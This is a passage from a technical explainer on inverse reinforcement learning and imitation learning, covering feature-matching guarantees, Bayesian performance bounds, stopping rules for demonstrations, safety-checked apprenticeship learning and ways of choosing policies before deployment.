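then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's value is within ε of the uniform mixture's. For fifteen features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 400,000 teachers, but only 46 steps from each. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the number may be large, and mention an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people. Both Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning can supply the matching policy.

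Matching the teachers' average is useful only if the average is good. The second theorem shows that it is, as long as the noise is small. A short calculation explains why. Let π* be the optimal policy for w* and π_i the policy of teacher i. The teacher's loss is

w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π_i)) = w_i·(μ(π*) − μ(π_i)) − η_i·(μ(π*) − μ(π_i)).

The first term on the right is never positive, because π_i is optimal for w_i. The loss is therefore at most the length of η_i times the distance between the two sets of counts. If each weight has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected length of η_i is at most σ√d. The distance between the counts is at most 2√d/(1 − γ), so the expected loss is at most 2dσ/(1 − γ).

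Noothigattu and colleagues likewise give a bound proportional to dσ for Gaussian noise, and extend it to other noise whose squares do not have very heavy tails. An example shows that the growth with d is unavoidable in the worst case. With fifteen features and γ = 0.9, noise of 0.01 in each weight limits the expected loss to 3, while returns can reach 38.7. Noise of 0.1 raises the bound to 30, which is nearly useless. Adding teachers does not reduce this loss, since a larger sample of slightly wrong teachers has the same average. A bias that all the teachers share also counts as noise.

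The third theorem states that no algorithm can do better than the uniform mixture in the worst case. Its proof uses a problem with one state and three actions in which a third of the teachers prefer each action, although one action is the best. A different set of true weights makes another action the best but leaves the teachers' choices unchanged. An algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart even with infinitely many demonstrations, so any rule for choosing among the actions does no better than the average teacher in at least one of them.

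The result supports feature matching as a goal when the true reward is linear in known features, every teacher is optimal for weights close to the true ones, the noise is independent across teachers, and the learner has data from a great many teachers. It doesn't cover the single two-minute drive or the expert who crashes on purpose. Syed and Schapire's method is not an easy alternative here, because teachers may disagree about whether a feature is good or bad, so the designer cannot fix its sign in advance.

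Feature matching is also not always the best available method, even with like-minded teachers. For problems with a single state, Noothigattu and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for the true weights most likely to produce the observed pattern of disagreement. They tested it with 500 simulated teachers and three actions. One action had a value of 2 and the others had a value of 2 − δ, so δ is now the advantage of the best action. When δ was below about 1, fewer teachers chose the best action than either of the others. The algorithm still identified the best action almost every time unless δ was very close to zero, whereas a policy that matched the average would have chosen the worse actions in most runs. The algorithm requires the problem to be identifiable and the form of the noise to be known. Noothigattu and colleagues know of no existing work that could extend it directly to problems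 with more than one state.

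## What would be a better test of when to stop?

A better test would directly estimate the performance gap, in units of return, for the policy that will run, and attach a probability to that estimate. Matching feature counts closely limits the gap only when the reward is linear in the features, and even then the limit may apply to a set of policies rather than the one in use.

"Stopping" also covers three decisions that are easy to confuse: when to end the rounds of the algorithm, when to stop asking the expert for demonstrations, and when to put the policy to use. Suppose the designer will accept a gap of at most 1. If the estimated gap has stayed at 3 for the last ten rounds, more computation is unlikely to help, but more demonstrations might. If new demonstrations bring the estimate down to 0.5, the expert can stop demonstrating. The policy may still be unfit for the road, because the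 estimate rests on assumptions that the designer cannot check from the demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng's tolerance decides only when to end the rounds, and their second theorem covers only the number of demonstrations.

### Sampling rewards that fit the demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to assign a probability to each of many candidate rewards. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) use these probabilities to test a policy.

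1. Assume that the expert picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, and c expresses how reliably the expert chooses good actions.
2. Combine the probability of the demonstrated actions under each reward with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before seeing any demonstrations. The result is the posterior.
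3. Draw N weight vectors from the posterior with a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Keep the sum of the absolute weights at 1, because doubling the weights would double every shortfall.
4. For each sampled reward, find the best policy and compute how far the learned policy's value falls short of it.
5. Sort the shortfalls and read off a high quantile, with a correction for the limited number of samples. Stop if it is below the chosen limit.

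This test compares the learned policy with the best policy rather than with the expert. The expert cannot do better than the best policy, so a limit on the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy also limits its performance gap with the expert.

Two probabilities enter in the last step. The quantile level α sets how much of the posterior the test covers, so α = 0.95 ignores the worst 5 per cent of rewards. The confidence level 1 − δ allows for an unlucky set of samples. Brown and Niekum take the k-th smallest shortfall, where

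k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

The brackets mean "round up", and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence.

Suppose the learned policy on the toy road always drives in the right lane. Under a sampled reward with weights of 0.45 on the right lane and 0.55 on the middle lane, the best policy always drives in the middle and earns 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 more than the learned policy. Now suppose the designer samples 100 rewards, and the right lane is best under 90 of them, so the learned policy's shortfall is zero for those 90. Under the other ten, the shortfalls are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.1.

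The formula gives k = ⌈95 + 1.645 × 2.18 − 0.5⌉ = 99, and the 99th smallest value is 2.6, so the policy fails a limit of 1, even though the 95th smallest value, 0.9, would pass. With 1,000 samples spread in the same way, k is 961 and the bound drops to 1.4. No bound of this kind is possible with fewer than 59 samples, because the chance that they all lie below the true quantile would exceed 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent, but successive steps of a random walk are similar, so in practice the designer needs more samples.

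### How the Bayesian bound compares with feature counts

On 200 random 9-by-9 grids, Brown and Niekum compared their bound with the guarantee that Syed and Schapire derived from feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm produced the policy under test. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the true shortfall on average.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian bound, α = 0.95 | Feature-count guarantee |
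|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The Bayesian bound held in 98 per cent of cases. The feature-count guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the Bayesian bound was with one. In these grids, rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.9, so no policy could fall short by more than 20. The guarantee was therefore uninformative at all three sample sizes.

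A second comparison used the feature counts themselves. When the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the worst reward puts all the weight on the feature whose counts differ most, so the largest single difference bounds the gap in expected return. This bound is never looser than Abbeel and Ng's Euclidean distance. Brown and Niekum applied it to three driving policies, using one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random without hitting anyone.

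| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The safe policy looks worst by feature counts because it spends its time in one lane, while the demonstrator used all of them. The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly because it uses the actions in the demonstration, which show the driver repeatedly steering away from other cars. The ranking doesn't determine where to set the limit, though. A limit of 1 accepts only the safe policy, but a limit of 1.5 also accepts the one that ignores other cars.

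The bound can also help decide when to stop iterating. In a small navigation task, Brown and Niekum started from the optimal policy for the most likely reward and changed its action in one state at a time. They kept whichever change lowered the 0.99 quantile most, and stopped when no change lowered it. The single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The original policy acted as if the difference were small, while the final one avoided the red cells.

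### What the Bayesian test takes for granted

The test can fail when c is set too high for the expert's actual reliability. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20 per cent of the time and set c to 50, the bound often fell below the true shortfall. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound. The designer has to choose c, and no value helps with an expert who crashes on purpose, because the inferred reward would favour crashing and a policy that crashes would pass the test.

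The chosen features also limit the test. In the pedestrian example, suppose the absolute weights on "fast" and "near pedestrians" add up to 1. For any such weights, the best policy outscores the imitator, who drives fast near people half of the time, by 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. It also outscores the expert by 5, because the expert and the imitator have the same feature counts. Every sampled reward therefore gives both drivers a shortfall of 5, however many demonstrations there are. Under the true reward, the imitator's shortfall is 5 and the expert's is 0. The test would therefore reject a perfect copy of the expert if the limit were 1, and would accept the imitator if the limit were 6.

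The test can wrongly pass a policy when a feature is missing. If no feature registers accidents, no sampled reward penalizes them, and the bound can approach zero even for a policy that causes an accident every day.

Another drawback of the test is the computation it needs, since the random walk has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers. But the test works for any policy, including each member of a mixture. A designer who plans to run a mixture should test its members separately, because the average return can look acceptable even when one of them is dangerous.

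### When the expert can stop demonstrating

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same sampling method to let a robot decide when it has seen enough. They first change the units. A shortfall of 2 means little to someone who cannot write down the reward, so they divide it by the shortfall of a policy that acts at random:

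normalised shortfall = (best value − learned policy's value) / (best value − random policy's value).

A score of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior and finds the best policy for the most probable reward. It asks for another demonstration unless the 95 per cent confidence bound on the 0.95 quantile is below the user's threshold.

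Percentages are easier to choose than raw rewards, but they can hide large harms. If a random driver has 40 collisions an hour, the best driver has none and only collisions matter, a threshold of 0.3 permits 12 collisions an hour.

Trinh and colleagues compared the rule with two from supervised learning. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. The tests covered a grid, a driving task, a simulated moon landing and a task in which a robot has to avoid lava. Each rule received an F1 score, with 1 being perfect. The score falls when the robot stops too early or continues after its policy is good enough.

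On the grid and the driving task, the Bayesian rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The "unchanged policy" rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations there but scored much lower. A policy can stay the same simply because consecutive demonstrations carry the same information. In the two tasks with continuous states, the Bayesian rule needed the fewest demonstrations. Its F1 scores did not differ significantly from those of the held-out rule, so its advantage over that rule is that it takes less of the expert's time. By comparison, Abbeel and Ng's theorem would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a threshold of 0.1 on a set of grids, and about 65,000 for 0.5.

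These simulated experts were optimal. In a smaller experiment with some suboptimal demonstrations, the robot's judgement stayed more than 95 per cent accurate until about 30 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of stopping too early passed 5 per cent when about 20 per cent were suboptimal.

Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach the robot, with a threshold of 0.3, and to rate the final policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which rule was in use.

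| Stopping rule | Share of grid states demonstrated | Rating, grid | Share of driving states demonstrated | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy unchanged | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Agrees with held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not, which is unsurprising with 11 participants. The robot needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated experts. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people choose informative examples, whereas the simulation picked states at random. In the simulated tasks, letting the robot ask about the state with the largest possible shortfall reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13 per cent.

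They also tried a rule that stops when the new policy beats an existing one by a chosen percentage. This suits a designer who already has a safe but mediocre controller. The percentage is a fraction of the old policy's value, so the rule works only when that value is positive. If the old policy has a value of −4 and the new one −2, the formula gives a change of −50 per cent even though the new policy is better.

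Trinh and colleagues state that the robot must share the demonstrator's features. The rule can detect when another demonstration would add little given those features, but not when a feature is missing.

### Checking a separate safety requirement

A designer who cannot specify a reward can sometimes still specify what must not happen. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) adds such a requirement to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. A typical requirement is that the probability of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps must be at most 20 per cent. A model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities from a model of the environment, tests every policy the algorithm finds against the requirement.

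Their first example shows why this is worth doing. On an 8-by-8 grid, the expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations given to the learner entered one. It is practically impossible for this expert to produce that many safe runs in a row, so the demonstrations were in effect a selection of successes. The learner assigned unsafe cells rewards like those of their neighbours, and its policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering one.

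When a policy fails the check, the checker produces a counterexample, a set of paths into the unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The learner computes the feature counts of these paths and treats them as behaviour to avoid. Its next weights have to serve two aims:

k × (expert's counts − safe policies' counts) + (1 − k) × (safe policies' counts − counterexamples' counts).

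With k = 1, this is Abbeel and Ng's original problem. After a failure, the algorithm lowers k to put more emphasis on safety. After a success, it stores the safe policy, records the current k as the new lower limit and returns to k = 1. It stops when a safe policy comes within the tolerance of the expert's counts, or when k can go no lower, in which case it returns the closest safe policy found. On the grid, the resulting policy had a 19.0 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell when the limit was 20 per cent, and a 4.2 per cent chance when the limit was 5 per cent.

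Zhou and Li prove that the output always meets the requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the safe policy the algorithm started from. The guarantee about closeness is weak because, on the grid, the starting policy could stay in the first cell.

In another test, a cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was too far to the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe.

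| Policy | Limit on violations | Probability of violation | Average steps upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | None | 49.1% | 165 |
| With safety check | 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| With safety check | 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| With safety check | 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | – | 0.0% | 8 |

The checker applies a requirement literally, so the safest policy, in the last row, lets the pole fall straight away, because falling near the centre breaks no rule. In a third test, a car had to climb a hill within 66 steps while keeping to speed limits near the edges. With Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the car broke the limits with a probability of 69.2 per cent and took 54 steps. When the permitted probability was 50 per cent, the car broke them with a probability of 47.2 per cent and took 55 steps. When it was 20 per cent, the car never reached the top in time.

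The probabilities are only as accurate as the model. For the cart and the car, Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data, so the guarantee applies to the model and may not hold for the simulator.

This approach lets the designer write requirements about any combination of states, including combinations that a linear reward cannot express. In the pedestrian example, the designer could forbid driving fast near people. If the algorithm starts from the slow policy that stays away from people, the weights on the two features remain equal throughout. The learner can then propose only that policy or the forbidden one, so it returns the slow policy, which loses nothing under the true reward. But the learner never finds the expert's habit of driving fast on empty roads, because its search for alternatives still uses the linear features.

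### Why a small error in the learned reward is not enough

A low average error in the learned reward would not be enough reason to trust the policy it produces, even if the true reward were available for comparison.

Suppose the toy road also has a verge, where 1 in 1,000 of the recorded steps took place. The true reward is 0.5 in the right lane and −1 on the verge. The learned reward is correct everywhere except on the verge, where it is +1. Its average error over the data is only 0.002. But a policy trained on this reward drives on the verge from the first step onwards. Its true value is −9, compared with 4.5 for the right lane, a loss of 13.5.

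A sufficiently small error does guarantee a good policy. If every state makes up at least a share p of the data, the largest error is at most the average error divided by p. Putting this error in place of ρ in the earlier limit of 2ρ/(1 − γ) gives

loss ≤ 2 × average error / (p(1 − γ)).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires an average error of at most 0.00005. The required accuracy depends on how often the rarest state appears in the data. For any fixed average error above zero, the verge can be so rare in the data that the same mistake goes unnoticed, and optimising the reward then produces a policy that visits the verge often.

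Held-out expert actions or human comparisons can replace the unknown true reward, but if they come from the same kinds of situation as the training data, they don't show whether the learned reward is right in other situations. A stronger test is to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward and examine what it does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* argues that earlier work mostly judged policies trained alongside the reward, which can hide a reward's failure to train a new policy. Its experiments used rewards learned from human preferences, and the severity of the failures depended on the design of the reward model and the make-up of the data.

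Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can fail this test even when its mixture is perfect, because it can finish with weights of zero. Retraining matters mainly to a designer who wants to reuse the reward. It still requires evaluating the new policy's behaviour directly.

### Choosing among policies when no reward is available

Training usually produces many candidate policies, from different settings or different moments in one run. Researchers often pick the one with the highest true reward, but inverse reinforcement learning is meant for situations where the true reward is unknown. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) studied other ways to choose, training more than 10,000 agents with three imitation methods on nine simulated tasks. They repeatedly drew 25 settings at random, chose one of the resulting policies without using the true reward,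 and then looked up its true score.

The best criterion was the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visited on its own runs and the states in the demonstrations. This distance measures how far one set of states would have to move to turn into the other. Policies chosen this way scored about as well as the demonstrator on average. Comparing actions in the demonstrated states worked less well, although policies chosen that way still reached at least 75 per cent of the demonstrator's score in some cases. The return under the learned reward was usually an even worse criterion. In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing during training, so scores from different moments are not comparable.

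This result is encouraging for feature matching, which also compares where the policy goes with where the expert went. But the study measured how well each criterion chose among candidates, and if all 25 candidates are bad, even the best choice will be bad. A small Wasserstein distance also doesn't measure the loss in units of return.

More recent studies of robots show how badly comparing actions can mislead. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of imitation policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. These policies learned actions directly instead of inferring a reward. He compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 attempts by a real robot arm. Within each kind of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often, but only because both measures improved with the number of training demonstrations.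 Across kinds, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

In 96 per cent of that policy's attempts, the arm never left its starting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the human demonstrator always moved. Staying still may even improve the held-out score, since it is the correct action during the pause at the start of many recordings. Removing those pauses from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, an improvement that the held-out errors did not predict. Feature counts measured on the robot's own runs would have revealed the problem immediately, if some feature depended on the arm's position.

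Cowling concludes that held-out action error is useful for deciding when to stop training, but not for choosing which policy to deploy. The advice about stopping has less support, because he tested only the final policy from each training run on the robot. The study therefore does not show whether success levelled off when the error did. All the results also come from one task and one laboratory.

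*Critical Interval MSE* (2026) also compares actions, but it leaves out errors that don't matter to the task. Its measure follows real performance more closely than the raw error does. The measure can still be inaccurate for a policy that solves the task in a valid way the demonstrations don't show, and it suits short tasks better than tasks that need planning or memory.

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) takes account of when an error happens. It measures how much successful demonstrations differ from one another in similar situations, and gives a step a score of 1 if the policy's action stays within that range and a lower score if it deviates further. It then multiplies the scores together as the run proceeds and averages the running products. If one step in a ten-step run scores 0.2, an ordinary average is 0.92 wherever the mistake occurs. The running-product score is 0.36 if the mistake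 comes at step 3 and 0.84 if it comes at step 9. Early mistakes lower the score more because they make the rest of the demonstration a poor guide to where the robot would be.

In simulation, the correlation between this ranking and actual success was 0.83, against 0.52 for the usual validation loss. The ranking placed the best version of the policy in its top three in 75 per cent of training runs. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues disturbed a policy in two ways that changed its average action error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered success by 4 percentage points and the new score by 1.4 per cent. Larger disturbances at the critical moments lowered success by 40 percentage points and the score by 52.7 per cent.

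The rankings also correlated with success in 1,800 trials on real robots. However, these results used scoring settings specific to each task, and in simulation, using the same settings for every task lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. Kim and colleagues stress that the score ranks policies relative to each other but does not estimate their success rates, and that the chosen policy still needs a trial.

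### Trials before deployment

A trial on the real system requires no features or model of the expert, but someone must be able to recognise success, or at least say which of two runs was better. Hussenot and colleagues warn that biased human judgement can lead to a biased choice of policy. Keeping the judge unaware of which policy is running, as Trinh and colleagues did with their stopping rules, removes one source of bias.

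The trial also has to resemble the conditions of use. Cowling's robot was used in dimmer light than in the demonstrations. With one set of policies, the robot started moving in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. For a driving policy, that means testing on roads and in traffic and weather that the demonstrations didn't include.

A success rate measured over ten attempts has an error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is often too much to separate two decent policies. Adding trials until one policy looks better does not solve this, because each extra look at the results is another chance to be misled. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows for repeated looks. The test stops early when the difference is obvious and continues when the policies are close, while keeping the probability of a wrong conclusion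 below a chosen level. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best earlier methods. However, it only identifies the better of two policies, and both may be too dangerous to use.

The same arithmetic applies to an absolute standard as to the quantile. If a policy completes 59 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than 5 per cent of runs. Showing that it fails in less than 1 per cent takes 299 runs, and less than 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. A single failure means that the designer needs more runs. Trials can therefore show that a delivery robot usually arrives, but they are a slow way to show that a car almost never hits anyone. For harms that rare, a designer also needs a model of the environment and an explicit statement of what must not happen.
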